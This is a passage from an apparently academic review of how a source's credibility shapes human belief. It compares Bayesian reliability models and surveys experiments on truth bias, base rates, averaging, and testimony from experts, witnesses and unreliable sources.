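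The wider range of reliability helps a listener benefit from distrusting a misleading source only if she first recognises that it is misleading. Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who each heard ten reports on one question from one source. The listeners began undecided about the question and mildly trusting, putting the source's average reliability at two-thirds. Under both models, they failed to recognise a source that always lied. They were about as accurate as a simulated listener who never changed her trust.

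A listener with no independent information cannot tell a consistent liar from a consistent truth-teller. The first lie leaves the undecided listener's trust unchanged but raises her belief in the falsehood from 0.50 to 0.67. When she hears the same lie again, it matches what she now expects, so her trust rises to 0.70 and her belief in the falsehood to 0.80.

Merdes and colleagues then told the listeners how often claims of this kind were true. This helped the Olsson–Angere listener against misleading sources, although she still made many errors. When the source was very reliable and nearly all or nearly none of the claims were true, she did worse than a listener with fixed trust, because she relied so heavily on her expectations that she almost ignored the reports. Olsson describes how even someone whose observations are always correct can go wrong. If she starts out doubting a true claim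 and is not firmly confident in her observations, she may come to distrust them and then treat each correct result as further evidence against the claim. *Why Bayesian agents polarize* attributes the polarisation of simulated groups to the same combination of judging sources by expectation and allowing for systematic bias.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

Both models reduce trust to a single quantity, although the usual definition of credibility has two parts. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, tested a version that separates them. Madsen (2016), in *Trump supported it?!*, applied it to American presidential candidates. In the summer of 2015, he asked 252 Americans how likely four kinds of politician would be to support a policy that was in fact good and one that was in fact bad. The table gives their average answers and the likelihood ratios they imply.

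| Kind of politician | Would support a good policy | Would support a bad policy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy and expert | 80% | 23% | 3.6 |
| Trustworthy but not expert | 58% | 42% | 1.4 |
| Expert but not trustworthy | 35% | 60% | 0.58 |
| Neither | 18% | 71% | 0.25 |

To find the ratio for a real politician, Madsen weights the four rows by how likely the politician is to be of each kind. The participants, most of whom were Democrats, gave Donald Trump average ratings of 18 per cent for trustworthiness and 20 per cent for expertise. If the two qualities are independent, he had a 66 per cent chance of having neither. Weighting the rows gives a 29 per cent chance that he would support a good policy and a 63 per cent chance that he would support a bad one. The ratio is therefore about 0.46, which would lower belief that a policy was good from 50 per cent to 31 per cent.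 The participants' average belief after hearing of his support was also 31 per cent.

The two bottom rows contradict a simple theory of lying. A liar has to know the truth to avoid it consistently, so an expert liar should be more misleading than an ignorant one. The participants thought the reverse. They may not have had lying in mind. A politician who is both self-interested and badly informed has two reasons to support bad policies, and can do so sincerely. Whatever the explanation, adding separate scores for expertise and trustworthiness would miss that an untrustworthy source can be evidence against what it supports.

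The split also helps explain when trust should carry over from one subject to another. Hu and Ho (2024), in *Common Sense Reasoning about Source Credibility*, model a listener who knows broccoli but not avocado, and hears a source rate how healthy each one is. She uses the broccoli rating to infer how much the source knows, whether it wants to inform her, and whether it is biased toward a high or low rating. Her conclusions about the source's knowledge and helpfulness carry over to avocado, but those about bias do not, since a source may have a reason to promote one food and not the other. In their simulations, a listener whose experience of broccoli had been entirely good found the source more credible when it gave broccoli the top rating, while one with mixed experience found it more credible when it gave a middling rating. Hu and Ho have yet to compare these results with what people do.

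### Testimony and transmission

A doctor who says "you have the disease" is offering her own word as evidence. If she says "your blood test was positive", the test is the evidence and she is passing it on. Collins and colleagues call these the testimonial and transmission aspects of source reliability. For testimony, with random answers split evenly, the ratio is the one already derived:

testimony: likelihood ratio = (1 + r)/(1 − r)

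For transmission, the listener must also consider how good the test is. Let p be the probability of a positive test if the patient has the disease, and q the probability if she does not. If the doctor is reliable, she reports the result correctly, and if not, she reports a positive result half the time. Bovens and Hartmann's formula then gives

transmission: likelihood ratio = [pr + (1 − r)/2] / [qr + (1 − r)/2]

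If the test is perfect, p is 1 and q is 0, so the formula becomes the one for testimony. Otherwise, trust in the source can't raise the ratio above p/q. In the Marfan syndrome example, p was 0.70 and q was 0.07, so an entirely reliable report of the eye problem has a ratio of 10. The ratio falls to 6.0 if r is 0.9 and to 2.6 if r is 0.6. If the source with an r of 0.6 simply asserts that the patient has the disease, the ratio is 4, because a reliable source in the testimony model knows whether the patient has the disease and doesn't need the test.

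The formula also predicts an interaction: trust has a larger effect when the evidence is stronger. Suppose trust in the person relaying a test result rises from 0.6 to 0.9. For a weak test, with p at 0.6 and q at 0.4, the ratio rises only from 1.3 to 1.4. For a strong test, with p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, it rises from 2.8 to 6.1. If the test is useless, so that p equals q, the ratio is 1 at any level of trust. Hahn and colleagues made this interaction the central prediction of their experiments on arguments and their sources.

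Testimony and transmission require different kinds of trust. A receptionist with no medical training can pass on a test result as well as a professor, provided she reads out the right one. Her opinion about the diagnosis would be much weaker evidence. Most everyday messages mix the two, as when a doctor reports a result and then says what she thinks it means. Merdes and colleagues note that Bovens and Hartmann's model extends easily to transmission, but that how to extend Olsson and Angere's is less clear.

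### Where Allred and colleagues' framework fits

The framework that Allred and colleagues published in March 2026 also places credibility in the likelihood, but it covers more of the process from reading a statement to acting on it. In their simulations, a person considers degrees of truth from 1 to 6 and combines a prior for each with the likelihood of the information. The person then chooses an answer, or decides whether to share the statement, according to prospect theory, which describes how people weigh possible gains and losses. Credibility affects how the person evaluates the information, but Allred and colleagues specify only that a statement from a credible source is more probable if it is true than if it is false. They do not specify how much more probable a given amount of trust makes it, as Bovens and Hartmann's formula does.

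Allred and colleagues assumed that credibility acts on the likelihood, so their simulations illustrate that assumption and do not test it. They fitted the model only to data on repetition. With a likelihood biased towards truth and each repetition treated as fresh evidence, the model accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in average truth ratings as repetitions increased. A second version, with a different rule for choosing an answer and one adjustable parameter, fit about equally well, accounting for 89 per cent. Neither fit is evidence about whether a source's credibility acts on the likelihood or on the prior, because testing that would require ratings of the same claims from sources of different credibility.

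The framework treats distrust inconsistently, and the two earlier models also help show why this matters. Its simulation treats a discredited source as Bovens and Hartmann's coin-tosser, while its equations treat the source as anti-reliable, which Olsson and Angere allow. The difference is easiest to see when the source denies something.

Suppose a reader thinks the probability that a vaccine is safe is 0.30, and then a discredited website denies that it is safe. If she thinks the website is uninformative, her belief should stay at 0.30. If she thinks it is wrong 80 per cent of the time, its denial has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of safety, and her belief should rise to 0.63, just as if a source that was right 80 per cent of the time had told her the vaccine was safe. Any number of uninformative sources could say the vaccine was safe without moving her belief from 0.30, but if two independent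 sources that are each wrong 80 per cent of the time said so, it should fall below 0.03.

Comparing a trusted source with a distrusted one, as Hovland and Weiss did, cannot distinguish between these predictions. Collins and colleagues measured belief before and after the message and found that claims from unreliable sources lowered belief.

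## How could one tell an effect on evidence from an effect on prior belief?

A truth rating shows a reader's final belief, but not how much of it came from the prior and how much from the message. A message whose source gives it a likelihood ratio of 4 adds 1.39 to the reader's log odds, in natural logarithms. The rating would be the same if the source's name raised the prior log odds by 1.39 before the message arrived and the message then added nothing.

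More ratings of the same kind can't separate the two effects, because each rating is a single total with two unknown parts. An experiment that compares ten sources yields ten totals and twenty unknowns, however many people take part. Researchers who study partisanship have a similar problem. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that rational learning often looks the same as motivated learning, in which people lean towards the conclusion they prefer.

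Some people may not form a prior at all. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) notes that a person can wait until all the information is in and then make a final judgment, without first settling on a prior or a likelihood ratio. Someone who reads "nurse" and "valium" at the same moment may do this. The evidence and prior-belief accounts can still make different predictions about such a person, but only about how the final judgment changes when an experimenter changes something else.

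### Which belief is the prior?

Part of the dispute arises because researchers use "prior" for at least three different beliefs. The first is belief in the claim itself before the message, such as how likely someone thought it was that valium relieves a cough. The second is a belief about what share of the source's statements are true. The third is a general expectation that statements are true, whoever makes them, which is what Brashier and Marsh mean when they treat base rates as priors.

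The source's record causes the most confusion, because it already includes the effect of the source's assertions. For example, a source might be given 2,000 claims and assert 80 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. Half the claims are implausible, each with a 30 per cent chance of being true, and half are plausible, each with a 70 per cent chance.

| | True claims | False claims |
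|---|---|---|
| Implausible | asserts 240 of 300 | asserts 140 of 700 |
| Plausible | asserts 560 of 700 | asserts 60 of 300 |
| All | asserts 800 of 1,000 | asserts 200 of 1,000 |

One reader bases her prior belief on the claim itself. She gives an implausible claim odds of 0.43, multiplies them by 4 because the source has asserted it, and reaches odds of 1.71, or a probability of 0.63.

Another reader starts from the source. Of its 1,000 assertions, 800 are true, so before reading the next one he gives it odds of 4 to 1 of being true. He then reads it and finds it implausible, as he does 30 per cent of the source's true assertions (240 of 800) and 70 per cent of its false ones (140 of 200). The ratio of those two percentages is 0.43, and multiplying 4 by this ratio gives odds of 1.71 again.

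The readers disagree only about what to call the numbers. Her prior is about valium, while his is about whether the source's next statement will be true, whatever that statement is. If somebody means only this by saying that credibility acts on the prior, their view doesn't conflict with the evidence account, and no experiment could decide between the two.

People also hold beliefs about a source before it speaks. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* simulates an election in which voters have estimates of how expert and trustworthy each candidate is. These estimates are prior beliefs in the everyday sense, but in the model they affect how much a candidate's word counts as evidence. A separate number represents belief in the claim.

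What experiments can test is narrower: whether knowing the source changes belief in the claim itself, apart from the source's having asserted it.

### Asking for belief before naming the source

The most direct test is to ask people how likely a claim is before they know who is making it, and to ask again afterwards. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds shows how far the message moved them.

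*The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes a way to fix the prior exactly. Participants first gave a median estimate, a number that they thought the right answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message about which side of that number the answer lay on, from a source that either always told the truth or always told a falsehood. Everyone's prior for the message was therefore 50 per cent, however much they knew about the subject. The experiment used this method to study trust in the source. As in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a message with a prior of 50 per cent gives no reason to trust its source more or less, so people who trusted the source more when they liked the message were not simply following Bayes' rule. The same method would suit experiments on credibility because it removes differences in prior beliefs.

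If participants see the source's name and its claim together, the change in their belief since the early question reflects both, and a rise in the prior caused by the name would look like an effect of evidence. The experimenter therefore needs to ask again when participants know that a nurse is about to say whether valium helps a cough but not what she will say. In Hahn and colleagues' model, belief should still be at 0.30 at that point. If it has already risen to 0.63, and the nurse's statement then adds nothing, the prior-belief account is right.

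A smaller rise at that point would be harder to interpret. A reader who hears that a nurse wants to talk about valium may guess that she will recommend it and adjust their belief before she does. Repeated questions can also affect the answers, since people who have just given a number may stay close to it to seem consistent, which would make every source look weaker than it is.

Another check is to vary the order of the information. Little and Nunnari used real endorsements of ballot propositions, and randomised both the party they came from and whether people saw them before or after the arguments. Under Bayes' rule, order doesn't affect the final belief, so neither a higher prior nor a higher likelihood ratio predicts a difference. If a source has more influence when people learn about it first, the source has probably changed how they read what came next, which neither account covers in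 its simple form.

### Crossing the source with the strength of the argument

The transmission formula provides another test because it implies that trust in a source relaying somebody else's evidence matters more when that evidence is strong. For example, a strong argument might have a likelihood ratio of 9 (90 per cent against 10) and a weak one a ratio of 1.5 (60 per cent against 40). The formula gives the ratio that each retains when it comes from a trusted or a distrusted source.

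| | Strong argument (9) | Weak argument (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted source (r = 0.9) | 6.1 | 1.44 |
| Distrusted source (r = 0.2) | 1.4 | 1.08 |
| Trusted divided by distrusted | 4.4 | 1.3 |

A change in the prior would not produce this pattern. If the trusted name doubled the odds of the claim before anyone read the argument, the final odds would double for both the strong and the weak argument, and the bottom row would contain the same number twice.

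People don't do these sums exactly. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, describe earlier findings that people tend to give too little weight to both their priors and new evidence, though this varies with the person and the situation. If the underweighting is constant, the test still works, because the change in the prior is reduced equally for both arguments. The test could fail if the weights vary between conditions, and Kopp, in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, found that they do. His 48 participants relied more on priors in artificial problems, such as drawing from urns. If people read a trusted source's arguments more carefully, and so give them more weight, the result would resemble the table even if nobody had considered whether the source was reliable.

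Finding no interaction would not establish the prior account either. The transmission formula applies when readers depend on the source for the evidence, as they do with a test result. But readers can often judge a printed argument for themselves, as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author. The source's endorsement is then a separate piece of evidence and, like a change in the prior, it multiplies the odds by the same amount whether the argument is strong or weak.

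There is also a problem of measurement. The prediction concerns log odds, while most experiments record ratings or percentages. Suppose that trust multiplies the prior odds by 4 and has no other effect. These are the resulting beliefs for an implausible claim and a plausible one:

| Prior belief | Argument | Distrusted source | Trusted source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Weak | 7% | 24% | 17 points |
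| 5% | Strong | 32% | 65% | 33 points |
| 60% | Weak | 69% | 90% | 21 points |
| 60% | Strong | 93% | 98% | 5 points |

The effect of trust is 1.39 in log odds in every row. In percentage points, it is twice as large for the strong argument as for the weak one when the claim is implausible, but a quarter as large when the claim is plausible. A researcher who analysed the percentages for the implausible claim would find the interaction that the evidence account predicts, even though trust had changed only the prior.

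Converting percentages to log odds solves the problem, provided that the percentages people give match how strongly they believe the claim. Ratings on a six-point truth scale can't be converted this way. A safer design would include a source that participants regard as uninformative, such as someone who tosses a coin to decide which test result to report. According to the evidence account, a strong result and a weak result from this person should both leave belief unchanged. If the source affects only the prior, the strong result should still persuade people more. Equal beliefs get equal ratings however the scale is stretched or squeezed, so this comparison is valid even for rough ratings.

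### Stating how many claims are true

Experimenters can also give participants the base rate and the accuracy of the evidence as separate numbers. Konuk, Navarre and Mascarenhas (2024), in *Effects of causal structure and evidential impact on probabilistic reasoning*, did so with a story about a village parade. A priestess chose 100 men, and a ritual then picked 50 of them as leaders. In both versions of the story, the leaders were 30 youths and 20 elders, so a leader had a 60 per cent chance of being a youth. In one version, 70 of the original 100 men were youths, and the ritual was less likely to pick a youth than an elder. In the other, only 40 were youths, and it was more likely to pick a youth.

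The 352 participants in the analysis should have given the same answer to both versions. Instead, they gave more weight to the ritual, which was the evidence, than to the make-up of the original group, which was the base rate. So if a source's name acts like a base rate, people might give it too little weight.

A stated base rate is itself a claim, and people may not believe it. Welsh and Navarro (2007), in *Seeing is Believing*, asked people to imagine surveying wildlife on an alien planet and to combine an earlier sample with a new one. The earlier sample was sometimes recent, local and the participant's own, and sometimes old, from elsewhere and collected by somebody else. In all 12 comparisons, the 14 participants in the analysis made better use of the earlier sample when they had reason to trust it. An observation from an untrusted sample counted for about a quarter as much as a new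 one, after allowing for people's tendency to undervalue large samples. Trust in whoever supplies a base rate therefore affects how far people adopt it as their prior.

Schmidt and Heck (2026) applied the method to truth judgments in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*. They told some participants that 30 per cent of the trivia statements they were about to judge were true, and others that 70 per cent were. In the third experiment, the figures were 25 and 75 per cent. The table shows how often people answered "true" to statements they had not seen before and were unlikely to know about.

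| Experiment | Participants | Statements | Told most were false | Told most were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no payment for accuracy) | 170 | True | 42.2% | 48.5% |
| | | False | 32.0% | 36.8% |
| 2 (small payment) | 208 | True | 51.6% | 62.9% |
| | | False | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| 3 (larger payment) | 240 | True | 47.9% | 62.4% |
| | | False | 37.4% | 52.2% |

People who expected more statements to be true answered "true" more often, and the increase was about the same for true and false statements. In the third experiment, the gap between true and false statements was 10.5 points in one group and 10.2 in the other, so the groups were about equally good at telling them apart. A higher prior should have this effect, but so should a lower threshold for accepting a statement, and Schmidt and Heck describe the effect as a change in guessing. Distinguishing between these explanations requires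 other measurements, such as response times.

The effect was also smaller than it should have been. A participant who knew nothing about the statements and had heard that only a quarter were true would have earned the most by always answering "false". People in that position still called more than a third of the false statements true.

In the two experiments with payment, the stated base rate also changed the effect of repetition. Having seen one of these little-known statements before raised acceptance by about 5 points among people who expected mostly false statements, and by 11 or 12 points among people who expected mostly true ones. If people treat familiarity as a sign of truth, the base rate seems to have changed how much they relied on it. This weakens the test, which assumes that stating a base rate changes only the prior, not the weight people give the evidence.

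A stated base rate can also lose its influence within a single judgment. Street and Richardson (2014), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, told people that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the speakers they would watch were truthful, and recorded their opinions moment by moment. The base rate affected people's early opinions, but as each speaker continued, every group came to lean towards believing the speaker. In their final answers, people who expected mostly truths were biased towards "truth", while those who expected mostly lies had no matching bias towards "lie". A prior should lose influence as information accumulates, so the fading effect of the base rate is what one would expect of a prior. But that doesn't explain why the later information favoured belief in every group.

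### The general lean towards belief

This lean towards belief, often called truth bias, is the best-known support for the prior account. In Brashier and Marsh's experiments, ratings of ambiguous new claims averaged 0.30 above the midpoint of a six-point scale. Adding an expert's name raised ratings by the same amount in the first experiment by Nadarevic and colleagues. An expectation of this size could therefore affect ratings as much as a good source does.

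People can also learn from their surroundings what to expect. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* describes experiments in which participants read a news feed of mostly true or mostly false headlines. They made more errors on the rarer kind of headline, and made those errors faster. In a computational model of their answers, their intuitions worked like Bayesian priors. Orchinik (2024) adds in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation* that these intuitions carried over into new environments.

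Of these results, this one comes closest to supporting the prior account, since a feed resembles a source, and a feed's good record made its next headline more believable. But the participants had learned something about the next headline in general, like the reader who started from the source's record. A supporter of the evidence account could say that they had learned how much to trust the feed.

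People sometimes show a truth bias even when they have no reason to expect that what they hear is true. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, had 74 students listen to two crime reports, each read by a man and a woman taking turns. They told the students that one of the voices would give false details from unrelated reports, which should have made that voice uninformative. The students still judged an offender more harshly when the false details made his crime sound worse (d = 0.57, or 0.48 if they also had a distracting task). The bias persisted in a later experiment with equal numbers of true and false statements.

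A high prior is a poor explanation for this, because the students had been told which statements to ignore. They may have forgotten which voice said what. Or, as the psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed, people may have to accept a statement briefly to understand it, and can reject it only afterwards. In either case, some of the tendency to believe comes from how people process and remember statements, and would exist even if they had no prior expectation about whether the statements were true.

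Work on lie detection also suggests that people adapt less than the news-feed experiments imply. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Serota, Park and colleagues (2014) varied the share of honest messages in three experiments, and accuracy rose in a straight line with that share. People who adapted fully would have done well both when nearly every message was honest and when nearly every one was a lie. One would expect a straight line if judges believed about the same proportion of speakers regardless of how many were honest.

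### Do trusting people believe more?

If a general expectation of honesty shapes truth judgments, trusting people should call more statements true. Bertram, Lalot and colleagues tested this in three preregistered studies (*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, 2025). Participants first reported how readily they trusted others, how trustworthy they thought people were, and what percentage of people they thought would lie to them in any given interaction. In a second session, they judged statements that a separate group had found neither believable nor unbelievable, such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature".

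| Study | Participants | Material | Judged true | Odds ratio for readiness to trust | Odds ratio for belief that others are trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 265 | 37 statements with no source | 52% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 190 | The same statements, supposedly by earlier participants | 50% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 223 | 10 statements by supposed court witnesses | 67% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

An odds ratio of 1 means that an extra point on the seven-point trust scale made no difference to the odds of answering "true". None of the six ratios differed from 1 by more than chance would explain. The margin of error in the first study makes a useful effect unlikely. If one person judged 50 statements in 100 to be true, someone three points more trusting would judge about 52 true at most.

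Bertram and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a hypothesis of no effect and a hypothesis of some effect. In the main analyses, the largest factor favoured no effect by 1,235 to 1, but Bayes factors depend on how large an effect the second hypothesis allows. When it allowed only small effects, the factor for belief in others' trustworthiness fell to about 1 in the second study and 2 in the third. The studies are therefore good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a very small one.

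The estimates of lying are the most direct test, because they are nearly a report of people's prior beliefs. Less trusting people expected more lies, but people who expected more lies called no fewer statements true. Similarly, in the courtroom study, participants who expected more witnesses to lie were no more likely to judge a testimony to be a lie. The averages alone look like an effect of prior belief, because participants expected just under a third of witnesses to lie and judged about a third of the testimonies to be lies.

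A general expectation about how often people lie, at least one that people can report, therefore seems to explain little about why some people believe more than others. Bertram and colleagues caution that their single question may have measured this expectation badly, or that the expectation may operate automatically. People who expect many lies may also expect most of them to be about money or relationships, and so have no special reason to doubt a sentence about alcohol and body temperature. The studies also never varied how credible a particular speaker was, and someone who thinks that most people lie can still trust what her own doctor says about valium.

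## What happens when experiments vary source, claim and argument separately?

A person's general view of how often people lie is a poor guide to how she will treat a particular doctor or salesman, so researchers also have to vary the particular source. In most truth-rating experiments, the source always asserts the claim, so a trusted name raises belief whether it strengthens the message as evidence or raises the prior belief. Researchers can distinguish these two accounts by having the source sometimes deny the claim. A name that strengthens the evidence should move belief further up when the source asserts the claim and further down when the source denies it, whereas a name that only raises the prior should push belief up in both cases.

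### Used cars and mechanics

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked 121 students to price hypothetical used cars. The students usually saw a car's blue book value, the standard American price for its model, age and mileage. They also saw an estimate from someone who had spent half an hour inspecting and driving it. This person was an ordinary driver, someone who had taken car repair classes, or an expert mechanic. The person was also a friend of the buyer, the seller, or neither.

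An averaging model fitted the answers well. Each piece of information has a value in dollars, s, and a weight, w, and the final estimate is the weighted average:

estimated price = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

The subscripts stand for the student's initial impression (0), the blue book (1) and the source's estimate (2). Birnbaum and Stegner set the weight of the blue book at 1 and worked out the other weights from the students' answers. Among students who had to give a fair price, an estimate from an ordinary driver with no stake in the sale had a weight of 0.62, and one from a mechanic with no stake had a weight of 4.33. The initial impression had a weight of only 0.08.

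Suppose the blue book value is $500 and the source says the car is worth $700. Students would price the car at about $560 if the source was an ordinary driver and about $650 if he was a mechanic, according to the fitted weights. If the source said $300 instead, they would price it at about $420 for the driver and $340 for the mechanic. The mechanic's expertise adds roughly $90 in the first case and takes off roughly $80 in the second. If learning that a mechanic had looked at the car simply changed what students expected it to be worth, their prices would move in the same direction both times.

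Friendship with the buyer or seller had a different effect. Students expected a buyer's friend to talk the price down, so they treated his estimate of $500 as if it were about $538. They treated the same estimate from a seller's friend as if it were about $459. Expertise increased the effect of this bias. With a blue book value of $500, the fitted judgments differed between the two friends by about $33 if they were ordinary drivers and $56 if they were mechanics. Birnbaum and Stegner explain this by supposing that people correct an estimate for bias and then weight the corrected figure by expertise, so the correction has more effect when the source is a mechanic.

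The students' own role also affected how they weighed the estimates. Those advising a buyer gave more weight to the lower of two estimates, and those advising a seller gave more weight to the higher one. The weight people give a source's estimate can therefore depend on what they want to do with it, as well as on who the source is.

In *Combining information from sources that vary in credibility*, Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) had already found a similar pattern in judgments of car prices and of people. A student might learn, for example, that someone who had known a man for three years called him sincere, while someone who had known him for three weeks called him phony. In both tasks, making one source more credible reduced the influence of the other information.

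Weighted averaging is close to what Bayes' rule prescribes for estimating an unknown price. If the errors in each estimate follow a bell curve, the best guess is an average that gives more weight to more precise estimates. But for the probability that a claim is true, averaging and Bayes' rule can give very different answers.

### Taxis and witnesses

In 1983, Birnbaum and Mellers asked people how likely a used car was to last for a certain time, given the record of cars of that type and the opinion of a mechanic who had examined it. *Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* (2016), a textbook chapter by Birnbaum, describes that study and reports a similar experiment with 153 people on the web. They judged how likely it was that a taxi in a hit-and-run accident was blue rather than green. They knew the base rate, which was the share of night-time accidents that involved blue taxis. In most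 cases they also knew what a witness had said and whether that witness identified colours correctly at night 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

These are the average answers for the better witness at the highest and lowest base rates, with the answers that Bayes' rule gives:

| Accidents involving blue taxis | Witness said | Bayes' rule | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Blue | 96% | 78% |
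| 85% | Green | 59% | 48% |
| 15% | Blue | 41% | 53% |
| 15% | Green | 4% | 32% |

People used both the base rate and the witness's report, but gave each too little weight. In log odds, changing the report from "Green" to "Blue" moved the average answer between a third and a half as far as it should have, and changing the base rate moved it between a fifth and a third as far. As a result, in the two middle rows, people gave more weight to the witness even though the base rate should have outweighed the report.

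Averaging helps explain why the answers stayed so close to the middle, because an average can't be more extreme than the most extreme number in it. Under Bayes' rule, a base rate of 85 per cent and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time combine to give 96 per cent, which is higher than either figure because they are independent reasons to believe the same thing. Someone who averages the two figures gets an answer between 80 and 85 per cent. *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes* connects the finding that people often average with the finding that they are usually too cautious in problems that call for Bayes' rule, and counts both among the best supported in research on judgment.

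Averaging also predicts that weak evidence for a claim can lower belief in it. Suppose someone thinks a taxi is 85 per cent likely to have been blue, and then a witness says it was blue. If she would put the probability at 70 per cent from the witness's report alone, and she gives the two figures equal weight, her belief falls to 77.5 per cent. Under Bayes' rule, a report from a witness who does even slightly better than chance should raise it.

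The taxi answers had this pattern. On a graph of the answers against the base rate, the line for cases without a witness was steeper than the lines for cases with one, and it crossed two of them. This can happen only if hearing "Blue" sometimes made people less sure that the taxi was blue than hearing nothing, or if hearing "Green" sometimes made them surer. To check whether people were following Bayes' rule but didn't believe the stated numbers, the chapter fits a version of the rule in which the base rates and the witnesses' accuracy can take whatever values best fit the answers. This version still doesn't produce the crossing, and its squared error is more than five times that of the averaging model.

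The averaging model complicates tests that compare changes in log odds, because those tests assume that people underweight their priors to a constant degree. In the model, a credible source reduces the weight of everything else, including the prior. The source could then seem to have changed someone's prior belief when it has only made that person rely on it less.

Birnbaum and Mellers also got quite different results depending on whether each person saw several base rates or only one. In the taxi experiment, each person saw several and clearly took them into account. The older claim that people ignore base rates came from comparing groups that had each seen only one. Similarly, a reader who sees only one source may give less weight to its credibility than a participant who has just seen a good source and a bad one side by side.

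### The nurse, the drug addict and the valium

Collins and colleagues ran experiments that were closer to everyday testimony. In the first, 99 people, mostly from mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden, rated six claims from 0 to 10 for how convincing they were, before seeing any source. They then imagined hearing each claim from a particular person and rated it again. Each participant saw either plausible or implausible claims, and either reliable or unreliable sources. The plausible version of the valium claim was that the best remedy for a severe cough is to drink plenty.

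On average, reliable sources such as Michael the nurse raised ratings by 1.84 points, while unreliable ones such as Michael the drug addict lowered them by 0.72. When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 paid online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, reliable sources raised ratings by 2.23 points and unreliable ones lowered them by 1.73. The fall was statistically significant in both experiments.

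Collins and colleagues conclude that people can treat a source as anti-reliable, meaning that they take its assertion as evidence against the claim. Olsson and Angere's model allows this, but Bovens and Hartmann's does not. The falls in belief could have other explanations, though. Naming a drug addict as the source may only have removed an assumption that the claim came from somebody sensible, as may have happened with the layperson in Nadarevic and colleagues' experiments.

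Averaging could also explain the lower ratings, at least for the plausible claims. If a reader rates the advice about drinking 8 out of 10, gives a drug addict's word on the subject a 5, and averages the two, her rating will fall even if she doesn't think the addict's advice is evidence against drinking. The same averaging would raise her rating of an implausible claim that she had rated 3. The falls of 0.72 and 1.73 combine plausible and implausible claims, so they can't show which explanation is right. A fall for the implausible claims alone would be much better evidence of anti-reliability.

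In the valium example, a reader may also suspect that the drug addict praises valium because he likes taking it. This would make his praise poor evidence without making his other claims unreliable. In Birnbaum and Stegner's terms, discounting his praise for this reason is a correction for bias, and it might not apply if he recommended something he had no motive to praise, such as water.

### Surprising claims and trust

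According to the models of source reliability, a surprising claim should also lower trust in whoever makes it. Collins and colleagues tested this by having people rate a source's reliability from 0 to 10, read what the source had said, and then rate the source again.

| Experiment | Participants | After a plausible claim | After an implausible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 131 | +0.45 | −1.12 |
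| Replication | 79 | +0.51 | −0.20 |

Plausible claims raised trust by about half a point in both the original experiment and the replication. In the original experiment, implausible claims clearly lowered trust. The replication did not confirm this fall or rule out a modest one, because credible values for the change ranged from −0.64 to +0.22.

People who rate the same source twice may guess that the experimenter expects their rating to change. Another experiment, with 416 people, avoided this by never asking about reliability. In one version, participants imagined overhearing Michael the nurse recommend either valium or plenty to drink for a cough. Michael later told them, "The new medicine Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes." They rated only this second claim. Other participants saw only the second claim.

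Participants rated the second claim 0.64 points more convincing when the first had been plausible than when it had been implausible. Most of this difference seems to have come from the implausible claim, which lowered ratings by 0.56 compared with no first claim, while a plausible one raised them by 0.09. Neither of these comparisons with no first claim met the standard Collins and colleagues had set for a clear effect, so the 0.64-point difference is the firmer result.

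Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts some imbalance. In the earlier worked example, where the listener starts with trust of 0.6, her belief in a neutral claim from the source should be 0.80. If the source has already made a claim with a prior of 0.3, it should be only 0.74, and if that first claim had a prior of 0.7, it should be 0.84. On a ten-point scale, that is a loss of about 0.6 points and a gain of about 0.4. The observed loss is very close to this, and the observed gain is smaller but within the margin of error. The agreement is encouraging but shouldn't count for much, because the worked example used round numbers chosen for illustration, and ratings of how convincing a claim is are not probabilities.

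Participants didn't know that the first claim was false, and on average they hadn't thought the implausible claims absurd. They had rated them about 3 out of 10 in the first experiment and about 4 in the replication. A source can therefore lose influence just by saying something its audience doesn't expect.

### Shortcut, argument or bias

Psychologists who study persuasion have usually explained source effects with dual-process theories, which distinguish careful thought about arguments from quicker, less effortful judgment. The best known is Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model. In this model, people who are able and willing to think carefully about a message, or "elaborate" on it, judge its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. In a classic experiment that Collins and colleagues describe, the source mattered most when the topic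 had little bearing on people's lives, and the quality of the arguments mattered most when it had a lot. Chaiken (1980) set out a related theory in which people use simple rules, such as trusting experts, instead of thinking in detail.

People who apply a rule like "experts are usually right" without reading the argument are using a rough estimate of a likelihood ratio, so the rule is hard to distinguish from the evidence account. The theories differ more about what happens when people do read the argument. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, the source can then serve as an argument itself. For example, an attractive person who advertises a beauty product provides visible evidence that it works. The source can also affect how much people think and how confident they are in their thoughts.

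Shelly Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran found in 1994 that a source can also bias how people read an argument. According to Collins and colleagues, an expert source changed the direction of people's thoughts when the message was ambiguous and the task was important. For example, a reader told that most patients "felt some improvement" might assume a substantial recovery if the report came from a professor, but a placebo effect if it came from the manufacturer.

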